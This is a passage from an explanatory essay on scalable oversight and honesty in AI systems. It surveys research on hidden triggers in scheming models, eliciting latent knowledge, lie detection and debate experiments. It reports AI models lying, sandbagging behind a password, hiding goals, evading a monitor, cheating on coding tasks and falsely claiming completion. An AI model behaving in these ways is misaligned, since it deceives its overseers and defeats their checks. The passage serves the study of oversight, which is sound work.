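These methods show what a model can do once people have trained it to. The company with the payment system already knows that the system can send money, but it needs to know whether the system would ever steal. For that, *When can we trust model evaluations?* recommends studying the system's internal workings, for example throughout training to make sure that it never becomes deceptive. The post lists a key assumption for each kind of test, such as "no evaluation gaming" for the simplest. For tests based on understanding, it puts three question marks in place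 of an assumption, because researchers did not know how to measure how well they understood a model.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

A scheming system can treat every situation as a test until it sees something that no tester could have faked, so it doesn't need to be good at spotting tests. Christiano's example is the factors of the number RSA-2048. Nobody is known to be able to find them, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

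Suppose a system behaves badly only if its input contains two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. Nobody knows these factors during training, so nobody can show them to the system, and it behaves well throughout. If somebody factors RSA-2048 fifteen years later and the factors appear in the system's input, it will behave badly. Many other facts are easier to recognise than to fake. For this reason, *When can we trust model evaluations?* expects a sufficiently cautious system to be better at telling tests from real use than any tester is at disguising a test.

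The RSA-2048 policy also shows a limit of epistemic dominance. The payment system has a plan, so an observer can ascribe to it the belief that it will take the money once the limit is high enough. An overseer that dominates the system's beliefs will know this too.

The RSA-2048 policy could be one line of code, with no plan involved, that multiplies pairs of numbers and compares the result with a stored number. Until the factors appear, the line finds no match and has no effect, and the system may have no belief about what it would do if there were a match. An overseer could therefore know everything the system knows today and still have no guarantee about how it will behave later.

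Someone who read the code might notice the line, but they would be learning how the program runs, and Christiano required an overseer to know only the facts the program knows. Those facts may be enough to reward the right actions during training, but a guarantee about every later situation also requires some knowledge of what the program would do in new ones.

The usual way to look for rare bad behaviour is adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the first system misbehaves, and the first system is then trained to behave correctly on them. This doesn't work on the RSA-2048 policy, even if the adversary understands the policy perfectly, because the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

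Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input without producing it. For example, the adversary could say "the system sees the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer would then work out from the system's internals how it would behave. Some descriptions must be excluded. No system can behave acceptably in "a situation in which it kills everyone", so an adversary could use this description to make any system look unacceptable.

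Triggers that may not exist are harder to decide about. A system could be built to misbehave only when given a file whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such files exist, but nobody has proved it, so the adversary can't show that the system would ever misbehave.

An overseer could also change the system's internals, for instance by forcing the part that checks for the factors to register a match. If the policy is one line of code, this would expose it immediately. But the same method might wrongly flag a harmless system that contains a model of how an enemy would act, because a small change could make that model control the system's behavior. It might also miss a policy that is scattered through the network in scrambled form.

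### The guarded diamond

An overseer that can't judge a system by its behaviour could try asking it what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. Latent knowledge here is knowledge that affects what a system does but doesn't appear in any output that people can check.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show if the vault carried out a proposed series of actions. People watch some of these predictions and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good.

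This search can't distinguish a safe diamond from convincing footage of one. One series of actions might trap a thief at the door, while another might let the thief take the diamond while showing the camera a false picture. Most series are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge them by the footage, which looks equally good in both cases.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous for safety to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. A person who goes to check the vault is also a kind of sensor, and a capable enough system might incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

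The predictor seems to have the missing information, since it could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless its calculations represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter honestly answers no, the overseer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works or any of the system's reasoning.

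Training the reporter is difficult because people can provide correct answers only in situations they understand, for example when a weak AI system runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They then have to hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

Christiano and colleagues consider a simple case where the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

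Suppose people ask two reporters whether the diamond is still there. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the actions and the predicted footage.

| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
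| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only when the footage is fake, which is also when the person is wrong. If the training data contains 10,000 questions that people answered correctly, both reporters score 100%, and a million more such questions would not change that. But if people missed the theft in 50 of the 10,000, the human simulator still scores 100% while the direct translator scores 99.5%, so training favours the dishonest reporter.

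One way to get better answers is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows it is gone, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong.

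But a reporter could imitate a more careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses, and score perfectly again. It would still say the diamond was safe if the system used a 101st weakness that no person could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues believe that debate and amplification don't solve this problem either, even if every other objection to them were overcome. Both methods would help people give better answers, but a reporter can imitate people who have that help. They conclude that training also needs something that favours the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

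Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it fails. The breaker doesn't need to show that the case is likely, so these cases are weak evidence of how often real training would produce a human simulator. They chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

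They do exclude some far-fetched failures. A reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it would say "banana", but they expect ordinary methods for keeping models simple to prevent this. The RSA-2048 policy looks similarly arbitrary, at least if nothing in the system has a reason to adopt it. A human simulator is more plausible because predicting what people will say is a useful skill, and training rewards it directly.

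### A theorem about training for honesty

Friedl and colleagues made this argument precise, and proved in 2026 that a certain kind of training can't guarantee honesty. They describe a system's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how facts affect one another, what the system observes when it answers, and what determines its reward. A variable is latent for people who can't observe it directly, and the rewards they give can't depend directly on it.

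In one example, a system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, which its developers also see. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects all three measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. The developers can check an answer about the temperature but not one about sunshine.

Three definitions matter for the result:

- An answer is truthful if it is correct.
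- An answer is honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable.
- A system is robustly capable under certain conditions if it earns the highest expected reward under all of them.

In symbols, write *Y* for the variable in question, *o* for what the system observes, and P for the system's own probabilities. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

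A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes repeat a mistaken offside call. He is honest, since he believes the call, but not truthful. Another referee, whose linesmen are always right, might overrule a correct call because he believes they have been bribed, and he too would be honest. If each referee earns a reward for every decision that an infallible video check later confirms, both have an incentive to say what they believe.

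Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, honest answers and truthful answers are the same once a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewarding truthful answers then also rewards honesty, but the evaluator must be able to tell which answers are true.

Suppose an engineer evaluates a system that labels code as correct or incorrect. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, such as always missing one kind of bug, the system earns the highest reward by making the same mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all settings of the kind they study, every robustly capable system is then an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think most likely. Random mistakes are less harmful because a system can't learn to copy them.

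The main theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes at all during training. It has four conditions:

1. The reward depends on whether the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is always right during training.
3. The evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, such as one involving code with an unusually subtle bug.
4. The training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions, so it may produce any of them.

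Under these conditions, an indifferent training method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because the simulator always gives the evaluator's answer and so earns the highest possible reward.

The theorem shows only that a method "may" produce a simulator, so it would hold whether the method did so once in a trillion attempts or every time. It rules out a guarantee, but an overseer can't use it to judge how likely a simulator is. The theorem also relies heavily on its fourth condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The result is still useful because it shows exactly which assumptions a successful method would have to break.

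One way to break them is to use an evaluator who would also be right in situations outside training. An ascription universal overseer would roughly meet this requirement, since nobody who trusted it would expect it to be wrong about something the system knew. But we would still have to solve the earlier problem of building one.

The other way is to use training that isn't indifferent, such as a method that favours simpler or faster programs. If the honest system happened to be the simplest one that fits the data, a method that favoured simplicity could find it every time. The theorem doesn't exclude this. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, but strictly this holds only for training without such a preference. Christiano's estimates of complexity suggest, however, that a preference for simplicity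 might favour the wrong system. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but suggest that future work could base feedback on a system's internals, which might distinguish an honest system from a simulator even when their answers are identical.

The theorem also assumes that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables. An overseer therefore faces this problem even if it doesn't have to translate a description of atoms into a description of people. In practice, it may have to do that translation too.

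Economists have known for decades how to make honesty the best strategy in particular cases. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time. Friedl and colleagues point out that eliciting latent knowledge instead requires a system that stays honest when nobody rewards it for a particular answer.

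### Experiments with dishonest models

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing methods make language models more honest or detect their lies. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The tests covered five settings and used models made by the AI company Anthropic.

| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour |
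|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lies when given a role that encourages lying |
| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gives wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm |
| Password Lock | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Solves maths problems correctly only when given a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Follows instructions in cipher but denies knowing about them |
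| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | Pursues a hidden goal but denies having one |

The cipher setting is a small version of the diamond problem. Each request comes with an extra instruction, written with every letter shifted 19 places along the alphabet. One such instruction told the model to present its answer as a series of live updates, and it did. When asked directly what the secret instruction was, the model said it wasn't aware of any. An overseer who couldn't read the cipher would have no way to check this denial, but the model must be able to read the instructions, because it follows them.

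In the auditing game, earlier researchers had given the model documents about 52 invented flaws in the models that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. Beyond those 47, the model also showed a general tendency to seek high scores from whatever model was scoring it.

Wang and colleagues didn't allow any method to use labelled examples from the five settings. An overseer who most needs a lie detector won't have such examples either. The methods could use unrelated material, such as lists of true and false statements or examples of honest answers to other questions.

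Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. The most effective extra training, which taught them to answer honestly when users encouraged deception, raised this to 52%. Adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. General honesty training therefore also reduced lies that the researchers had given no feedback on, but even with the prompts added, about a third of the answers were still dishonest.

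Lie detection proved harder to improve. Wang and colleagues measured detectors by their AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Asking the same model whether its statement was true already gave an average of 0.82. Asking a version with the extra honesty training gave 0.88, the best result.

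To see what 0.88 might mean in practice, suppose that the detector's scores for lies and for honest statements follow two bell curves of equal width. If the overseer accepts false alarms on 5% of honest statements, the detector catches about half of the lies, compared with just over a third at 0.82. If one statement in 100 is a lie, then 10,000 statements produce about 50 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The alarms would help an overseer decide which statements to investigate, but would not be reliable enough to establish which ones are true.

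More complicated methods, such as truth probing, did worse than simple prompts and training. Truth probing examines a model's internal activity for signs of whether it represents a statement as true. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to get around the 2026 theorem by giving feedback on a model's internals, but it covers only the probes available at the time, and probes may improve.

The results could also be too optimistic about a system with a plan. The extra training taught some of these models to lie, but not to keep up the lie consistently in other contexts, so a model that lied in one conversation often identified the lie when the researchers showed it the transcript in another. But the payment system would have a reason to keep up its lies in the second conversation too.

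### Deciding what a model believes

To score a lie detector, researchers need to know which statements are lies, and therefore what the model believes. In Harm Pressure, there is good evidence of what the model believes, because Wang and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly when there was no sign of harmful intent and wrongly when there was. The model therefore probably knew the right answer both times.

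It is less clear whether the model in Password Lock is lying. The researchers trained it to imitate the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 on maths problems without the password, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 on problems with it. They counted an answer as a lie if the model was right at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points without it. But most prompts contain no password, so the wrong answers are the model's normal behaviour. It may believe them, or it may have one set of beliefs with the password and another without it.

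Wang and colleagues had some evidence that the model could recognize its wrong solutions. When they showed it transcripts of its own solutions, still without the password, it distinguished correct from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. They also had the model continue a conversation by writing the user's next message. The exchange ended with the model admitting a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones, so an admission only about doubles the odds that the solution was wrong.

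A universal overseer would have to match both sets of beliefs, so nobody would need to choose between them. Researchers scoring a lie detector do have to choose, because they label each answer as a lie or an honest mistake, and the detector's score depends on those labels.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind see this as the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief to achieve something, and compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door to get into the garden when it doesn't need to go out, perhaps only because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A detector for scheming systems has to catch deception like the poker player's, and success at detecting the kinds shown by the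 stick insect or the dog may not be evidence that it can.

It is often hard to tell which of these an AI system resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided on the loan. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

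Prompts can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Many experiments induce deception by giving a model a role to play. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House. If it denies that the facility exists, it might be trying to deceive someone or just acting as instructed. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes. In that case, a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest both times.

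Researchers can avoid judging a model's intentions by looking only for statements it believes to be false, as Wang and colleagues did, but they still have to show what the model believes. They can also read the model's written reasoning, deliberately train models to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use. Smith and colleagues consider all of these valuable but insufficient on their own. Written reasoning is a reasonably good source of labels for current models but may not be for later ones. A model trained to deceive raises the same questions about belief and motive as any other model.

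A detector developed on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, since machine learning methods often generalise in this way. But researchers could test whether a detector that catches the password-locked model would also catch the payment system only if they had a system that they knew, without relying on the detector, was deceiving people for a purpose.

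## What experiments show about the knowledge an overseer needs

Researchers can test an overseer without knowing what a system believes, as long as they know the right answers themselves. They give questions to a judge who knows less than the system, let the system argue for an answer, and count how often the judge answers correctly. The judge may lack a document that the system has read, the skill to solve the problem, or any background in the subject. The loss in accuracy depends a good deal on which of these is missing.

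### Judges who don't know the field

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people who had no expertise in the subjects they judged. Each question paired a true statement with a false one about one of ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them.

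Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. They had no secret source, so their advantage over the judges lay in general knowledge and skill at arguing. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, whether true or false, and the judge could question it. Accuracy there did not meaningfully change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

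The debate figures mean that 38 of the 92 judges answered correctly at first and 53 did at the end. That improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

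Language models judged the same questions, and most of them already had background knowledge of the subject. GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate and 90% afterwards. So a judge with background knowledge that had read no debate did far better than people without that knowledge who heard both sides argued well.

However, a judge that knows the right answer can still abandon it after reading a fluent argument for a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 84% to 77% after consultancy, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48% after debate.

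Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Judges who had read a debate answered correctly 61% of the time, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers were that confident, so an overseer who acted only on such answers would have to set aside nearly three-quarters of the cases and would still be wrong in a quarter of the rest.

Using more human judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. For language models, the benefit of discussion depended on whether the panel included different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted judge who was right gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while one who was wrong switched to the right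 answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one overseer share the same gaps in knowledge, and discussion can spread a mistake among them.

### Missing information and missing skill

Earlier debate experiments gave the judge a different handicap by letting only the debaters read and quote the story that the questions were about. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) both used this design. In Khan et al.'s experiments, people who saw only the question and the possible answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for people who had read a debate. Language models acting as judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one.

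A single adviser who had read the story was much less reliable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in Khan and colleagues' study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence.

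A quotation can help a judge who lacks information, but it helps less when the judge can see everything and still can't work out the answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks where the judge had all the information, such as mathematics and coding, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An overseer facing an opaque heuristic is often in this position. It can read the program and look at the photograph, but it needs help working out what they imply.

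In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when this kind of help works, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test unconnected with Christiano's organisation. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, saw the whole problem and the exchange, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

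The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that calls everything correct scores badly. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in debates where it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks |
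|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

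Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it benefited as much as judges that could solve far more. It could test a critic's claims without finding the answer itself. If the critic said that the proposed rule gave the wrong result on one of the example grids, the judge could check by applying the rule to that grid. For code, the critic could name an input on which the program fails. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

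The judges in the three successful pairs ended up within three points of the critic's own score. This is encouraging for an overseer with little skill, but it makes the overseer's reliability depend on the critic's. If the critic misses an error, the judge will probably miss it too, and the critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of one independent critique.

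Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The critics in their experiment were also free to give their own assessments, whereas Carro and colleagues made one debater defend a falsehood. A critic that tried to mislead the judge might do more harm than these results suggest, especially on questions that no single input or grid can settle.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

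An overseer's mistakes matter more when a system learns from them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by having a small language model play the part of the human overseer. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers then checked whether the larger model had merely learned to imitate its teacher. They measured its success by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

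gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives typical figures. On a set of science questions, the small model, Qwen-1.8B, reached 83.8%, and the larger Qwen-14B reached 93.4% with correct labels. A student that learned from the small model and scored 88.6% would have recovered half the gap.

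With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model several years older, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also trained it to favor its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about language, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. But the students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task in the study closest to the work of an overseer who rewards a system during training.

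Later work has clarified when a student can outperform its teacher. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 labelled examples memorised them all, including the mistakes, and did about as well as its teacher on new cases. Another student, with 20,000 examples, became almost perfect on new cases while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. This disagreement is expected, because a student that has learned the task will agree with an unreliable teacher only when the teacher is right. When training continued, however, the second student matched more of the labels and got worse at the real task.

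More data can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes every time. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a class of statistical models, that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer. A better procedure exists in theory, but the paper calls it impractical.

A strong student can also do worse than its weak teacher when test conditions change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), this happened for 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation in ImageNet-C, a collection of degraded photographs. So the 2023 result holds in some settings, but an overseer can't assume that a stronger student will filter out the overseer's mistakes.

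*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports better results from using the weak labels selectively. The strong model learns to identify the questions it can already answer and trains on its own answers to them. This reduces the harm from wrong weak labels, but it lets the strong model decide when to ignore those labels, which is a poor safeguard if the model has any incentive to mislead.

All of these experiments also depend on somebody having the right answers, which are needed to score the student, the teacher and the ceiling in the formula. An overseer with only its own labels will see the student disagree with some of them, but can't tell from this whether the student has surpassed it or gone wrong.

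### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An overseer could instead close the gap by acquiring the system's knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), using a chess program that had learned by playing, without studying human games. It plays better than any person, and its most unusual plans go against principles that people teach.

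The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that were stronger along the line of play it chose than along the lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and looked for positions that illustrated it. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and testing it on others. They tested whether it was new by checking whether they could reconstruct the pattern better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

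Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words.

Four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

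Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, and no comparison group studied other positions. The scoring also counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

One of the puzzles shows what a person can learn from an opaque heuristic. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can attack it, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The detour draws Black's pawn forward and exposes Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later White gives up its queen, which leaves White with the better position but would lose the game if the pawn hadn't moved.

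A grandmaster can confirm that the pawn matters by playing out the moves, without knowing anything about AlphaZero's network. Christiano asks an overseer for roughly this kind of understanding. Schut and colleagues had trouble going further. They acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and warn that their descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmasters could use some of the concepts before anyone could state them properly.

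The experiment leaves out the overseers who most need help. Its four players rank in the top 0.004% internationally, so it doesn't show what an ordinary club player would have learned. The filters also kept only concepts that the weaker AlphaZero could learn from examples. Many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar or applied to only one position, but some may have been useful and hard to teach.

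A study of another chess network suggests that the most useful knowledge may be the hardest to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play.

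People can, however, keep using a strategy that they would almost never have found themselves. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, had 1,155 people collect points by moving through networks of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Of 600 people in groups without a machine player, one discovered it. Another 15 groups began with three machine players that had found it in training, and people in later generations could choose whom to copy from the previous generation. In nine of those groups, people were still using the strategy four generations after the machines had gone.

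About 30% to 50% of the people in the groups that began with machines could also state the strategy in writing. That is a good result for a discovery that came with no explanation, but a heuristic spread over millions of weights may not fit into one sentence the way this strategy does.

Observational evidence is harder to interpret. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and found that players now leave more interdependent fights unresolved, much as AI programs do. But the change began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat a top professional, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it.

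None of these studies directly measured whether people could tell when a machine's concept applied. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing this by having a person who has studied a concept predict whether the machine will find it in a new position. An overseer would learn more from this test than from counting matching moves, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons.

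### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

AlphaZero was rewarded for winning games, not for impressing grandmasters, but AI systems that do research may learn partly from people's approval of their work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that learning from approval will concentrate a system's mistakes where reviewers are least able to catch them. They are concerned about plans to have AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

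Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. If reviewers reward work that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 100 errors and miss 100. Training then reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second. Reviewers now find 18 errors and miss 82. The agent looks more than five times as reliable to them, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 18%.

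In this example, the number of undetected errors falls slightly. It would rise if the agent learned that some kind of undetected error makes its papers more persuasive. The plagiarism case was similar, because copying raised the overseer's score. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that make the work look better, such as overstated conclusions, and weaker for mistakes that don't affect how reviewers see it.

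An AI agent may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. It may produce more papers than people can read carefully, and eventually its arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

Even correct papers can mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each provide three-to-one evidence that a system is safe. If they are independent, their combined evidence is 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rest on a false assumption that would have produced the same results for a dangerous system, the combined evidence is only about ten to one. Someone who started at even odds should then think there is a 9% chance that the system is dangerous, instead of about 0.002%.

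Other sciences recover from shared mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but eventually gave up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may not get this chance, because researchers might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after a dangerous system has been released.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters who trained with a weaker judge improved at mathematics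 but also learned to exploit the judge.

Other results suggest that better review can counteract the effect. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which systems trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than systems given ordinary training on AI feedback. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairs where a critic helped, judges' rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. But their study measured verdicts on finished work and did not train a system against those verdicts, so the critics never faced a system that had learned what critics overlook.

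Expert review of AI research is harder to use as evidence in either direction. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written mathematical proofs that were compelling but false. They also report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These cases show that AI systems produce bad work that looks good. But somebody noticed the problem in every case, so these examples can't establish how many errors reviewers missed.

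Researchers need an answer that the reviewers don't have to count the errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or having non-experts review work that experts can judge reliably. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with AI help. This would show which errors the second team misses, although errors that people plant may be easier to recognise than those that remain after training.

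### The knowledge that made a difference

Of the kinds of knowledge debate could supply, access to the facts of the case had the largest effect. Khan and colleagues' human judges gained 28 points when debaters could quote a story the judges hadn't read. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, being able to check a specific objection added 7 to 16 points, even for a judge that could rarely solve the problem itself. It didn't help judges that didn't do the checking or whose critic knew no more than they did.

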